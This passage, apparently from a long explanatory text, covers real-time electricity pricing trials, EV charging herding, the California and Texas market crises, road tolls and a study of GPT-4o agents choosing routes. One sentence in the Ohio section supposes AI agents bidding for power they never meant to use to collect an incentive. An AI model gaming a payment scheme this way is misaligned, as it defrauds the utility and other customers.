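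American Electric Power, a large utility, used the same design in Ohio in 2013, this time with a tariff that state regulators had approved. About 200 homes on four feeders bid for air conditioning (Widergren, Subbarao and colleagues, 2014, *AEP Ohio gridSMART Demonstration Project Real-Time Pricing Demonstration Analysis*). These homes were too few to relieve the feeders, which served about 2,000 homes, so the researchers created artificial shortages by setting the limit below the current load. In simulations with 35% of homes participating, the system cut load by about 5% during a regional peak of three and a half hours, and by nearly 8% during a two-hour local peak.

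Widergren and colleagues found that the thermostats responded less to ordinary price changes for a day after each artificial shortage. This follows from the bidding formula, which compares a price's difference from the average with the standard deviation of prices over the past 24 hours. Each shortage raised that standard deviation. In the example above, a price $25 above average raises the temperature setting by 2°F, but if a recent shortage has tripled σ to $75, the same price raises it by only 0.7°F. Four percent of residents overrode their thermostats during two-hour events, and 10% did so during four-hour events.

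The Ohio households were also well protected from the prices. According to *Customer Engagement in AEP gridSMART Residential Transactive System* (2014), the utility promised that their annual bills would be no higher than on the flat rate. During a local shortage, the thermostats responded to a high price, but the utility returned the extra revenue to the customers. It also paid an incentive to households whose bids were too low to get power. The incentive was safe from manipulation because an installer fixed the quantity in each bid and standard software calculated the price. If AI agents could write their own bids, they could ask for power they never meant to use, bid slightly too low to get it, and collect the incentive. A trial with standard thermostats couldn't show how common this would become.

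### When automatic responses destabilize prices

In both trials, the thermostats signaled to the market in advance how they would respond to each price. Roozbehani and colleagues analyzed a simpler arrangement, in which every home receives the wholesale price and devices respond freely, and found that it can make prices unstable.

In the basic model, the operator expects demand in the next five minutes to equal demand in the last five, and sets the price at the cost of producing that much. Consumers change their demand in response, and the operator uses the new demand to set the next price. Whether the price settles down depends on the ratio of the elasticity of demand to the elasticity of supply.

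Suppose the elasticity of supply is 0.5, so producing 1% more power requires a price about 2% higher, and the price starts 10% above the level that would balance the market. If the elasticity of demand is 0.25, consumers use 2.5% less than they would at balance. The operator plans for that lower demand and sets the next price 5% too low. The following price is 2.5% too high, and the errors keep shrinking toward zero. If the elasticity of demand is 0.75, consumers instead use 7.5% less at first, so the next price is 15% too low and the one after that 22.5% too high. The size of the error is multiplied at each step by the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity, which is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

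Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market is stable if the ratio stays below 1 at every price. Above 1 it may become unstable, but in one of their examples the ratio reaches 2 and the market is still stable because part of the demand does not respond to price. Even below 1, random changes in demand cause price swings whose upper bound is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio), so the bound is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5.

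This is the same instability that too large a step causes in price updating, but here the producers' costs determine the step, not the operator. When generators are close to full output, producing a little more power costs a lot more, so supply is inelastic and the ratio is high. Automatic responses are therefore most likely to destabilize prices when they are most needed. In the paper's simulations, forecasts based on a weighted average of past demand failed to stabilize the market from some starting points once the ratio passed about 1.05.

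The model leaves out line congestion and generator limits, so it can't predict what share of automated homes would cause problems on a particular grid. It does imply that small trials will miss these problems, because when only a few customers see the real-time price, everyone else's demand hardly responds and the ratio for the whole market stays low. Roozbehani and colleagues expect concerns to arise when a large part of the population is on real-time prices. A trial in which a few hundred thermostats or AI agents cause no problems is therefore weak evidence about how a million would behave.

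Bids avoid this problem because the operator can calculate the clearing price before anyone responds to it. But the bids have to be accurate, and in the Ohio trial the air conditioners seem to have used more power than their bids stated.

### Car chargers that start together

Most customers with time-varying prices have a tariff with fixed cheap hours, which is simpler than a five-minute market. The price doesn't react to demand, so it can't oscillate, but every device has the same incentive to start at the same time. This herding is clearest with electric cars, because one charger can draw more power than the rest of a house.

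In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) recorded charging in 96 British homes. The company ev.energy scheduled the charging for the cheap hours of each home's tariff, typically 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. The researchers then fed the recordings into simulated networks of 120 and 205 homes and varied the share of homes with electric cars. When 10% of homes had them, charging spread across the night and had little effect. From about 20%, a new peak appeared around 1 a.m., and above 30% it was higher than the traditional evening peak, at worst 2.4 to 4 times as high. The 30% threshold was the same in both networks and did not depend on where along the line the cars were. The synchronized charging was recorded in real homes, but the networks were simulated and the other household demand was a standard profile, so the exact threshold may differ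 elsewhere.

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, provide stronger evidence that the tariff itself is the cause. They randomly assigned 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada, to three groups. Owners in the first group received 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home in off-peak hours. Owners in the second received the same payment at any hour but let software schedule the charging. The third group was a control. They then sorted the cars into sets of ten and calculated how much each set would have overloaded a shared transformer.

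| | Peak-hour overload | Off-peak overload | Highest demand, compared with control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper off-peak hours | −70% | +133% | +24% |
| Scheduled by software | −66% | no clear change | −17% |

The off-peak discount moved charging out of the evening, as intended, but the cars then overloaded the transformers at night. On days when it charged at home, each car took about 22 kilowatt-hours at about 7 kilowatts, which takes a little over three hours. Ten cars that all start at 10 p.m. draw 70 kilowatts. If their charging were spread evenly over the eight discounted hours, they would draw only about 28.

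Owners overrode the scheduling in fewer than 1% of charging sessions, but 20 of the 70 cars in the scheduling group left the trial, compared with 9 of the 70 in the discount group. Nine of the 20 left because of password errors caused by the scheduling software's frequent connections to Tesla's system. Bailey and colleagues reran the analysis assuming that the cars that left had charged like those in the control group, and scheduling still did much better than the discount.

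The discount failed because the cheap hours reflected spare capacity in the electricity system as a whole, not on the overloaded transformer, which served about ten homes. Turk, Schittekatte and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Distribution Network Tariffs in the US*, expect the same kind of tariff to raise the cost of expanding local networks as electric cars spread. Bailey and colleagues think that hourly prices based on the wholesale market would probably make the problem worse, because there would be fewer cheap hours to choose from. In their view, the right price would have to vary by household as well as by hour, which customers and regulators are likely to resist.

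Samende and colleagues propose a compromise that combines a quantity limit with payments. The network operator would give each charging company a capacity allowance based on local conditions, pay it for staying within the allowance, and pay it more for spreading its customers' charging over time. They have not yet tested whether this prevents the peak.

### The British start delay

As a simpler safeguard, Britain's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require new home and workplace charge points to wait for a random time before they start or change their charging. The delay is up to 600 seconds by default, but charge points must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and let the maximum be adjusted over a communications network. According to *United Kingdom*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, the delay is meant to stop charge points from all switching on or off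 at once, which could destabilize the grid.

Starting each charger after a random delay makes demand rise gradually. If 1,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each start in the same second, demand jumps by 7 megawatts. With random delays of up to ten minutes, it rises by about 0.7 megawatts a minute, which gives reserve generators time to adjust.

Delaying the starts by up to ten minutes does almost nothing to lower the peak. After ten minutes all 1,000 chargers are running, and if each car needs three hours, demand stays at 7 megawatts until the first ones finish. The maximum delay of 30 minutes gives the same result. Halving the peak would require spreading the starts over about six hours, which would leave many cars not fully charged in the morning. The regulations may even strengthen the herding slightly, because they also require charge points to avoid weekday peak hours by default, including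 4 p.m. to 10 p.m. Chargers left on that setting are therefore more likely to start together at 10 p.m.

Chargers that adjust their use at the request of a network or energy supplier are exempt from the delay, according to *Smart charge point regulations explained* by myenergi, a British manufacturer. That makes sense when the purpose of the service is a quick response. But these centrally controlled chargers can all receive the same instruction at once, so they depend on whoever sends the instructions to stagger them.

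### Bitcoin miners and data centers

Computing can also respond to power prices, and how much it responds depends mostly on what the computing is worth. Bitcoin miners run machines that compete to process transactions for a reward, and electricity is their main running cost. If a machine earns $100 of bitcoin per megawatt-hour, its owner loses money running it whenever power costs more than that. Stopping is easy because a machine that is off for an hour loses only that hour's earnings.

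Bitcoin miners in Texas shut down when power is expensive. Riot Platforms, one of the largest, reported mining 333 bitcoin in August 2023, 19% fewer than in July, amid extreme heat and high power prices. The bitcoin was worth about $9 million, but Riot also received $31.7 million in power credits that month, most of it from selling back electricity it had bought in advance at a fixed price. So even a company with a fixed-price contract responds to the market price if it can resell the power. However, these figures don't isolate the effect of the hourly price, because grid operators also pay miners to be available for cuts, and large users in Texas can lower their transmission charges by using little power during the summer peaks.

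Data centers that run AI have much less reason to respond to prices. An AI processor that rents for $2 an hour and uses 1 kilowatt, including cooling, brings in $2,000 per megawatt-hour. Its owner gains from switching it off only when power costs more than that, which is 20 times the miner's limit. Ordinary price changes, such as the difference between $20 and $60 in the two-place example, would barely matter. A grid with many such data centers would need very high prices, or direct limits, to reduce their load.

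Some AI work can be delayed, though. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI processors by 25% for three hours during peak demand by slowing or pausing the more flexible jobs. The software was following requests from the grid, not a price, so the trial shows that such cuts are technically possible but not what price would lead owners to make them voluntarily.

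## Electricity markets in California in 2000–2001 and Texas in 2021

Two American electricity markets show how systems that rely on prices can fail. In California in 2000 and 2001, sellers drove prices up and collected payments for services they never provided. In Texas in February 2021, the price stayed at its legal maximum for more than three days, but many of the power plants it was meant to bring online were frozen or had no fuel.

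### California's market

California opened its wholesale market to competition in 1998. The large utilities sold many of their power plants and bought most of their electricity at auction. The California Power Exchange held an auction the day before delivery, and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) ran another market to correct imbalances close to delivery. Every seller in an auction received the clearing price, whatever it had offered. But the state had frozen most customers' rates, so rising wholesale prices gave those customers no reason to use less.

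According to the federal energy regulator, FERC (2020), the market worked well until May 2000, after a drought had reduced the region's supply of cheap hydropower. Wholesale prices then rose far above the frozen rates. Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the largest utilities, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and CAISO ordered rolling blackouts on several days that year. Senator Dianne Feinstein, calling for a criminal inquiry into the trading company Enron, said the state's power costs had risen from $7 billion in 1999 to $26.7 billion in 2001 (CorpWatch, *Internal Memos Connect Enron to California Energy Crisis*).

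### Enron's loop

Enron's lawyers had described at least ten of its trading strategies in memos, which investigators obtained in 2002. One, which Enron called Death Star, exploited the way CAISO managed crowded power lines. Companies told CAISO a day ahead how much power they planned to send and where. If the plans exceeded a line's capacity, CAISO charged companies sending power in the crowded direction and paid companies that scheduled power the other way, because opposite flows cancel out.

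Suppose the lines running south from Oregon through California can carry 1,000 megawatts, companies have scheduled 1,100, and CAISO pays $30 per megawatt-hour for power scheduled northward. An honest seller could run a plant in the south harder by 100 megawatts and replace the output of a plant in the north. The southward flow would drop to 1,000, and the seller would have earned its $3,000 an hour. A trader using the loop does something else:

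1. It schedules 100 megawatts northward from Lake Mead, on the border of Nevada and Arizona, to the Oregon border. CAISO pays it $3,000 an hour.
2. It rents space on lines outside CAISO's territory and schedules the same 100 megawatts from Oregon back to Lake Mead. If this costs $10 per megawatt-hour, the trader pays $1,000 an hour.

The schedules start and end in the same place, so no plant changes its output and no customer changes its use. The line is still 100 megawatts over its limit, and CAISO has to pay someone else to fix that before delivery. The trader keeps $2,000 an hour. In the words of the memo, Enron got paid "without actually moving any energy or relieving any congestion."

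The $30 price in this example may well have been what relief was worth, but CAISO mistakenly paid for a schedule without checking that any plant or customer would change its output or consumption. It also could not see the half of the loop outside its territory.

In another strategy, Load Shift, Enron overstated its customers' demand to make a line appear full, then sent its power by another route and collected congestion fees. Electricity Forum reports that the lawyers put the profit at about $30 million for 2000, and that a later Enron memo called this figure vastly overstated. FERC staff concluded that many of Enron's strategies relied on price manipulation and false information.

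### Withholding supply

A company that owns several power plants can raise the price of electricity by producing less, without submitting false schedules. It can report a working plant as broken, or offer the plant's power at a price too high for the auction to accept. Either tactic is hard to prove, because old plants do break down and owners can have legitimate reasons for a high offer.

Suppose demand is 40,000 megawatts at a price of $100 per megawatt-hour, and one company owns 2,400 megawatts of plants that cost $60 per megawatt-hour to run. It earns $40 on each megawatt-hour, or $96,000 an hour. It then shuts down 400 megawatts, 1% of the market's supply, while its competitors are already producing all they can. If the elasticity of demand is 0.1, the price has to rise by about 10%, to $110, to bring demand down by 1%. The company now earns $50 on each megawatt-hour from its remaining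 2,000 megawatts, or $100,000 an hour. It gains $4,000 an hour, and customers pay about $356,000 an hour more for slightly less electricity. Most of the gain goes to other generators, whose output hasn't changed.

With an elasticity of 1, the price would rise by only about 1% and the company would lose $14,000 an hour. In general, when competitors have no spare capacity, withholding a small amount is profitable if

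(price − running cost) / price < market share / elasticity

The company in the example has a 6% share, so the right side is 60% at an elasticity of 0.1, well above its 40% margin, but only 6% at an elasticity of 1. California's frozen rates kept elasticity very low, so even companies with modest market shares could profit from withholding.

When demand is low, competitors with idle plants can replace the output that a generator withholds, so withholding should be profitable mainly when demand is high. *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) found this pattern in data from June 1998 to October 2000. Prices were close to competitive in the low-demand months of the first two years and well above competitive levels in the summers.

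### Market power or scarcity

Borenstein and colleagues estimated each hour's competitive price from what it would have cost to run the last plant needed. They used these prices to divide the utilities' spending into production costs, the profits that cheaper plants earn even in a competitive market, and payments due to market power. Spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 21% of the increase to production costs, 20% to competitive profits and 59%, or about $4.1 billion, to market power. In *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2000), Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak had earlier estimated that market power raised the cost of power by about 16%, and argued that this was a lower bound.

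Generating companies blamed scarcity for the high prices. The economists Scott Harvey and William Hogan, whose work the generating company Mirant supported, argued that simple cost models leave out many real constraints, such as the time and money needed to start a plant, limits on emissions, and the need to save water behind dams. These omissions make the competitive price look too low and market power look too large. This is a serious objection to any exact estimate of market power, but it explains less well why the gap between actual and competitive prices nearly disappeared in months when suppliers had more competition.

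The FERC staff investigation summarized in *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) found significant manipulation but concluded that it could not have succeeded without the shortage, the flawed market design and the inconsistent rules. Scarcity and market power are hard to separate partly because scarcity creates market power. A company can't profit from shutting down 400 megawatts of capacity while its competitors have 4,000 to spare.

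Fuel costs complicate the estimates further. Gas was the main fuel for the plants that set the electricity price, and FERC's *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) found that manipulation of the gas market had helped push that price up. A calculation that takes gas prices as given therefore includes the increase caused by manipulation as a genuine production cost.

Some buyers also tried to move prices. In *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets*, Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues found that day-ahead and real-time prices were converging until early 2000 but diverged sharply starting in May. They attribute the divergence partly to one buyer's attempt to use its size to hold prices down, and partly to rules that changed too fast for traders to exploit the price difference.

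### Price caps and other safeguards in California

California's early price caps applied only to power from inside the state. Enron avoided them with a strategy called Ricochet, in which it sold California power to a buyer outside the state and then brought it back as an import exempt from the caps. In June 2001 FERC closed this loophole by limiting wholesale prices across the whole West. It also required generators to offer the power they had available.

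A price cap can cause a shortage by making some production unprofitable, but it can increase supply when companies are withholding production to raise the price. If a cap holds the price at $100 in the example above, shutting down 400 megawatts lowers the company's profit from $96,000 to $80,000 an hour, so the company earns more by running every plant. The cap works only if it is above the cost of running the most expensive plant that the grid needs.

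The Associated Press (2003) attributed the quick end of the crisis to the cap and the changes that came with it. The timing supports this, but gas prices were also falling, new plants were opening, Californians were using less electricity, and the state had begun buying power under long-term contracts. The cap didn't stop every form of false scheduling. CAISO (2002) found that Enron sharply reduced its overstatement of customers' demand in late 2000 but resumed it from August to November 2001, after the cap had taken effect.

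Later safeguards dealt more directly with manipulation. In 2005 Congress let FERC fine manipulators up to $1 million a day. In 2009 California replaced its few large pricing zones with prices set at thousands of locations, which account for individual transmission lines within the state. It is hard to say how much manipulation these changes prevented, since nobody can count the schemes traders decided not to try.

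### The Texas freeze

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. Its market pays generators for the energy they produce, not for standing ready, so prices have to rise very high in a shortage to make reserve plants worth owning. A formula adds to the price as reserves shrink. In February 2021 the maximum price was $9,000 per megawatt-hour, also the regulator's estimate of what customers would pay to avoid losing power.

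*The Texas Deep Freeze of February 2021* (Hartley, Medlock and Hung, 2023) reports that by February 14, extreme cold had knocked out nearly 20,000 megawatts of capacity, while demand had climbed to almost 70,000. Soon after midnight, ERCOT ordered utilities to start disconnecting customers. The grid normally runs at a frequency of 60 hertz and can survive at 59.4 for at most nine minutes. It spent just over four minutes at or below that level, and a complete collapse would have left the state without power for weeks or months, as the Supreme Court of Texas explained in *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (2024).

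The disconnections reached about 20,000 megawatts, and at the worst point almost 4.5 million homes and businesses had no power. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was unavailable, nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT had ever served. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports at least 210 deaths, most of them connected to the power outages. Some people froze to death, and others died of carbon monoxide poisoning while trying to keep warm.

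### The $9,000 order

On February 15, while millions of people had no electricity, the wholesale price fell at times to about $1,200 per megawatt-hour. Customers who have lost power can't add to measured demand. ERCOT was also holding some plants in reserve to keep the grid stable, and it believed those reserves were causing the pricing formula to set prices as if the disconnections had ended.

Any system that combines a price with a hard cap can have this problem. In the example of three agents sharing 16 units, suppose the operator refuses the large agent's request for 10. Measured demand falls to 6, and the updating rule lowers the price, even though an additional unit has become more valuable. To avoid this, the operator has to include refused requests when it measures demand.

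The state's Public Utility Commission met that evening and ordered ERCOT to do this. The commission reasoned that "if customer load is being shed, scarcity is at its maximum," so the price should be at its maximum too. From 10:15 p.m., ERCOT added 19,000 megawatts, the amount it had disconnected, to the demand in one of its pricing calculations, which raised the price to $9,000.

London Economics International's *Analysis of ERCOT market prices during February 2021 winter storm event* (2021) recalculated prices without that adjustment. The power company Vistra, whose subsidiary Luminant was challenging the orders in court, paid for the study. The calculation used published data and ERCOT's rules but could not show how companies would have behaved at lower prices.

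| Period in February 2021 | Average price per megawatt-hour | Estimated price without the orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15th, from 10:15 p.m. | $9,000 | $5,168 |
| 16th | $9,000 | $4,194 |
| 17th | $9,000 | $2,614 |
| 18th | $9,000 | $758 |
| 19th, until 9 a.m. | $8,840 | $965 |

### Why the high price did so little

While ERCOT was disconnecting customers, $9,000 per megawatt-hour was a defensible estimate of the shadow price, because another megawatt-hour would have restored someone's heat. But raising the price from about $4,200 to $9,000 on the 16th could attract only suppliers that needed more than $4,200 and were able to run, which excluded plants with frozen equipment or no fuel.

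The disconnections made the fuel shortage worse. Many gas pipelines and storage sites use electric compressors, and utilities cut power to some of them because nobody had registered them as critical. Less gas then reached the power plants, which forced ERCOT to order more disconnections. In the 12 hours after ERCOT declared its highest level of emergency, gas plants with a capacity of 12,368 megawatts failed. Registering a gas facility as critical requires a two-page form. The utility Oncor had 35 gas facilities registered as critical before the storm and added 168 more.

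Hartley and colleagues calculate that Texas had enough gas in storage to cover the drop in production, if the gas could have reached the power plants. Production fell by 9.5 billion cubic feet a day, and storage sites could in principle release 17.5 billion. It is less clear how much of the drop came from lost power and how much from frozen wells. A gas industry survey attributed it mainly to lost power, but two reviewers of the study questioned the survey's reliability.

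Texas couldn't import enough electricity to end the shortage either. Neighboring grids were disconnecting their own customers, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Feb. 2021 Electricity Blackouts and Natural Gas Shortages in Texas* (2021) notes that the connections to them were too small to cover a deficit of 20,000 megawatts in any case.

Disconnected customers had no electricity use left to cut, and most households that still had power paid a fixed rate. At the wholesale price, electric heating that drew 5 kilowatts would have cost $45 an hour, but those households had no way of knowing it. Some large users had agreed to cut their use in emergencies, and about 5,700 megawatts of demand qualified for ERCOT's program. However, the program was designed for summer peaks of a few hours, and this shortage lasted for days. It also paid its participants extremely well while households lost power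 without compensation, which caused a political dispute.

Milder weather did much to end the shortage. By February 18, fewer than 5% of customers were without power, although more than 25,000 megawatts of generating capacity were still unavailable.

A high price can do more before an emergency than during one, because the prospect of earning it gives owners a reason to protect their plants. A 100-megawatt plant that ran throughout the orders would have earned about $74 million, compared with an estimated $20 million without them. But many owners had not prepared, even though the cap had been $9,000 for several years and a similar freeze had caused blackouts in 2011. Paying companies to build more plants might not have helped. ERCOT had expected to have 43% more capacity than it needed that winter, and Hartley and colleagues think additional plants would probably have frozen as well.

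### Thirty-three hours too long

ERCOT ended the last disconnections at 11:55 p.m. on February 17 but held the price at $9,000 until 9 a.m. on February 19. Potomac Economics (2021), the commission's independent market monitor, found that this violated the order, which applied only while customers were disconnected. The monitor estimated that ERCOT had overpriced energy by $16 billion.

Consumers lost less than $16 billion because many utilities owned power plants or had bought electricity in advance at fixed prices. After offsetting each company's purchases against its sales, Potomac Economics estimated that its recommended corrections would shift $5.1 billion between companies. About $3.2 billion of this was for energy bought and sold at the inflated price. Another $0.9 billion was for a separate error by ERCOT, which had let the price of reserves rise above $9,000.

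The remaining $1 billion was for electricity that was never produced. By this time, generators were offering more power than customers wanted, even at prices far below $9,000, so $9,000 was much higher than the clearing price. ERCOT told generators not to produce the excess, and its rules then required it to pay them for the profits they would have made.

The commission refused to correct the prices. It later argued in court that ERCOT had no fund from which to repay anyone, so any refund would have to come from other companies. Potomac Economics acknowledged that traders had already settled other contracts based on the original prices, which made a correction harder. It still recommended correcting at least the two smaller items, because even companies that had bought enough power in advance could not have protected themselves against those charges.

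Luminant, which said it had lost a net $1 billion buying power at $9,000, sued over the original orders. In March 2023 a Texas appeals court ruled that the commission had broken a law requiring competition to determine electricity prices. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision in June 2024, holding that the goal of competitive prices sometimes has to yield to keeping the grid running. It declined to judge whether the high price or the disconnections had saved the grid. Because the case concerned the commission's authority to issue the orders, the court didn't settle whether ERCOT had applied them for too long. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the commission could still recalculate the prices but does not have to.

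### What Texas changed

All three commissioners resigned after the storm. A 2021 law required power plants and some other energy facilities to prepare for extreme weather, and ERCOT invited gas suppliers to register their facilities as critical. These measures address the physical causes of the failure, which no price could have fixed once the storm arrived.

Texas also limited the damage a pricing error can do. The commission lowered the maximum price from $9,000 to $5,000. At that level, the same 33-hour mistake would have overpriced energy by roughly $8 billion instead of $16 billion. The 2021 law also requires a lower emergency cap once prices have been at the maximum for 12 hours within a day. A 2023 law restricts how the commission can give instructions to ERCOT and requires it to set criteria for verbal orders in emergencies.

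ERCOT got through cold spells in December 2022 and January 2024 without ordering rolling blackouts. This is encouraging, but neither cold spell was as severe and prolonged as the 2021 freeze.

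## Road tolls and surge fares

Overloading a road is less dangerous than overloading a power line, because extra cars only slow the others down. By Weitzman's reasoning, roads are therefore well suited to prices, since a toll set somewhat too high or too low delays drivers by minutes rather than causing a blackout. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber also adjust their fares to demand, but their drivers have learned to push fares up by withholding their cars.

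### The delay one driver imposes on others

Suppose 3,000 commuters can take either a ring road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a bridge, which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. Without a toll, drivers choose the bridge until it also takes 30 minutes, which happens at 2,000 cars. The bridge then saves nobody any time. If only 1,000 cars used it, they would cross in 20 minutes while the other 2,000 still took 30, saving 10,000 minutes in total.

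Drivers have no reason to avoid the bridge just to spare others the delay. When 1,000 cars are on it, one more car delays each of them by a hundredth of a minute, for a total of 10 minutes. A congestion toll charges the driver for that total delay, which is worth $5 if everyone values time at $30 an hour. With the toll, a 20-minute crossing costs a driver $15 in time and money, the same as 30 minutes on the ring road, and traffic on the bridge settles at 1,000 cars.

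Commuters are no better off at this point, because the toll cancels out the value of the time they save. The whole gain is the $5,000 in revenue, so it matters how the city spends it. If some drivers value their time more than others, those in the greatest hurry gain even before the city spends anything.

The right toll is hard to calculate from measured traffic because the toll changes the traffic. With 2,000 cars on the bridge, each one delays the others by a total of 20 minutes, which suggests a toll of $10. But a $10 toll would empty the bridge and reduce the measured delay to zero. That suggests no toll, which would bring the 2,000 cars back. A city that always charged for the last delay it measured would swing between these two states forever, which is the same step-size problem that arises in price updating. If the city moved the toll only halfway toward the measured value, it would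 reach the right toll of $5 in one step.

### Singapore and New York

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) adjusts its Electronic Road Pricing (ERP) tolls to keep traffic within a target speed range, so no one has to estimate what drivers' time is worth. The range is 45 to 65 kilometers an hour on expressways and 20 to 30 on arterial roads, according to LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026*. Each charging point has its own rates for different times of day. The March 2026 revision raised one expressway charge from 3 to 4 Singapore dollars between 7:30 and 8:00 a.m. and left the charges for neighboring time slots unchanged.

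This is close to price updating, with speed in place of total demand, but it differs in three ways. First, the recent increases have all been one dollar, however far speeds had fallen. Second, any speed within the range counts as good enough, so the tolls don't change with every small fluctuation. Third, the updates are slow. TheSmartLocal, a Singapore lifestyle site, reports that LTA usually reviews the charges every quarter. In LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 2 June 2026* (2026), increases based on traffic in April took effect on June 29. A two-month delay would be far too long for a data network, but it is tolerable for commuting, which follows much the same pattern every week. However, the toll can't respond to an accident or a storm.

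LTA also changes prices in advance when it expects traffic to change. The same review lowered charges at six locations for the June school holidays, when LTA expected lighter traffic. After Singapore eased its pandemic restrictions on workplaces in March 2022, LTA's *Revision of ERP Rates* (2022) identified 19 time periods at eight locations where speeds had fallen below the range, but LTA put off six of the resulting charge increases until after the school holidays.

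The rule is not applied automatically, however. The Orchard shopping district has had no charge since April 2020. Must Share News' *ERP will resume in Orchard area if road congestion worsens* (2026) reports that speeds there had been below the target range since October 2025, yet in May 2026 LTA was still only monitoring them. Similarly, LTA's *Revised ERP Rates from 1 September 2025* described speeds on two expressways as persistently too low but announced no further increase for them. A strict updating rule would have kept raising the price, but a public authority also has to consider what drivers will accept, so overuse lasts longer than it would under the formula.

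Since January 5, 2025, New York has charged most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day, and less at night. This fixed schedule is simpler than a toll that responds to measured speeds, but drivers pay the same on a quiet day as on a gridlocked one. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which collects the toll, reported roughly a tenth fewer vehicles in the zone in the first months. That figure is relative to the traffic officials would have expected from earlier years, so it can't fully separate the toll's effect from other changes. Comparing central Manhattan with the centers of similar cities over the same months would give stronger evidence, because fuel prices, seasons and office attendance affect them all, but another change unique to New York could still distort the result.

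### Language models choosing routes

Tolls work only if drivers respond sensibly to the cost of a route. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested how well language models do this. In the experiment, 18 agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose routes through a small network for 40 rounds. The design copied an earlier experiment with 18 human subjects. No route had a toll, but each route's cost rose with the number of agents on it.

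In the first game, the agents chose between two routes. Each route had one segment that cost every user 10 points for each agent on it, and another that always cost 210. If nine agents take each route, everyone pays 300 and nobody gains by switching alone, which makes this split a Nash equilibrium. The second game added a free link that let agents use both variable-cost segments and skip both fixed-cost ones. An agent pays only about 190 points for this shortcut if the other 17 split nearly evenly between the old routes, but when all 18 take it, everyone pays 360. That is the only equilibrium, and it is worse for everyone than the one without the link. Traffic researchers call this Braess's paradox.

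A toll of 120 points on the link would solve the problem. An agent that left the even split to take the shortcut would pay 310 points instead of 300, and in equilibrium nobody would take the shortcut or pay the toll. Everyone's cost would return to 300.

Language models don't remember earlier rounds unless the prompt describes them, so Goodyear and colleagues varied the description in three ways. The agents saw either the full transcript of the game or a short summary, either everyone's choices or only their own, and either their payoff or their regret, which is how much more they would have earned with the best choice. The table gives the average number of agents that took the shortcut in the second game. The equilibrium is 18, and the human subjects averaged 14.8.

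| What the agents saw | Full transcript | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regrets and own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The same model could therefore end up far from equilibrium or almost exactly at it, depending on how the prompt presented the model's own history. An operator who uses one prompt format to estimate how agents respond to a price could be badly wrong about how they respond under another.

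In the first game, about nine agents took each route on average with nearly every format, but the split swung widely between rounds. With full transcripts, the quieter route typically had only about 15% of the agents, compared with about 40% with summaries. In one example history, 13 agents chose one route, 17 chose the other in the next round, and 14 chose the first route in the third. The agents were herding, leaving a route together after seeing that it had been crowded. Goodyear and colleagues noticed that agents with full transcripts often considered only the last round, and that some correctly predicted the others would switch but switched along with them. The researchers describe these observations as anecdotal, and newer models may do better.

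Agents can be near equilibrium and still do badly. In the second game, the agents that best understood their own interests did worst, because they all took the shortcut. More capable agents might therefore make a toll both more necessary and more effective on a network like this one.

Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, reduced the swings by limiting how quickly travelers switched routes. When a language model alone set how travelers were divided among routes each day, traffic never settled reliably. They then had the model choose only which routes should get more travelers, while a fixed formula shifted travelers toward those routes in steps that shrank over time. For example, a step of 10% moves a route's share from 50% to 55%, whereas an unrestrained agent might move everyone at once. Traffic then settled close to equilibrium.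 With this method, the users make the small adjustments instead of the operator, but it works only if the agents' owners agree to use it.

When Sun and Li offered their simulated travelers a second toll road that was worse than the first, more travelers chose the first, even though its price had not changed. People show this "decoy effect" too. Demand from language-model agents can therefore depend on the other options available as well as on the toll.

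### Logging off to raise the fare

When riders outnumber available drivers, a ride-hailing app adds a surge fee, which discourages some riders and draws in more drivers. But the platform counts only the drivers who are online. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) cites a 2019 ABC News report that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, switched off their apps together several times a night, waited a minute or two for the fare to surge, and switched them back on to collect it.

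This is manipulation, because the drivers are still there and ready to work. It resembles the withholding by California's power plants, except that a plant owner loses the sales from the plant it shuts down, while a driver who logs back on quickly can still sell the withheld ride at the higher price.

In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) used a game between two drivers to work out when drivers gain by logging off to raise the fare. Suppose the normal fare is $10 and an average of 1.5 customers want a ride. The surge fee is zero if both drivers are online and reaches its maximum if neither is. If only one logs off, the driver still online is sure of a customer at a partly raised fare, and the other gets only the remaining demand. If both log off, they return together, share the customers equally and collect the full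 surge. The table applies their formulas to three cases and shows each driver's expected earnings.

| Customers and maximum surge | Both online | One logs off: online driver / offline driver | Both log off | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 customers, $5 | $7.50 | $11.67 / $5.83 | $11.25 | Both online |
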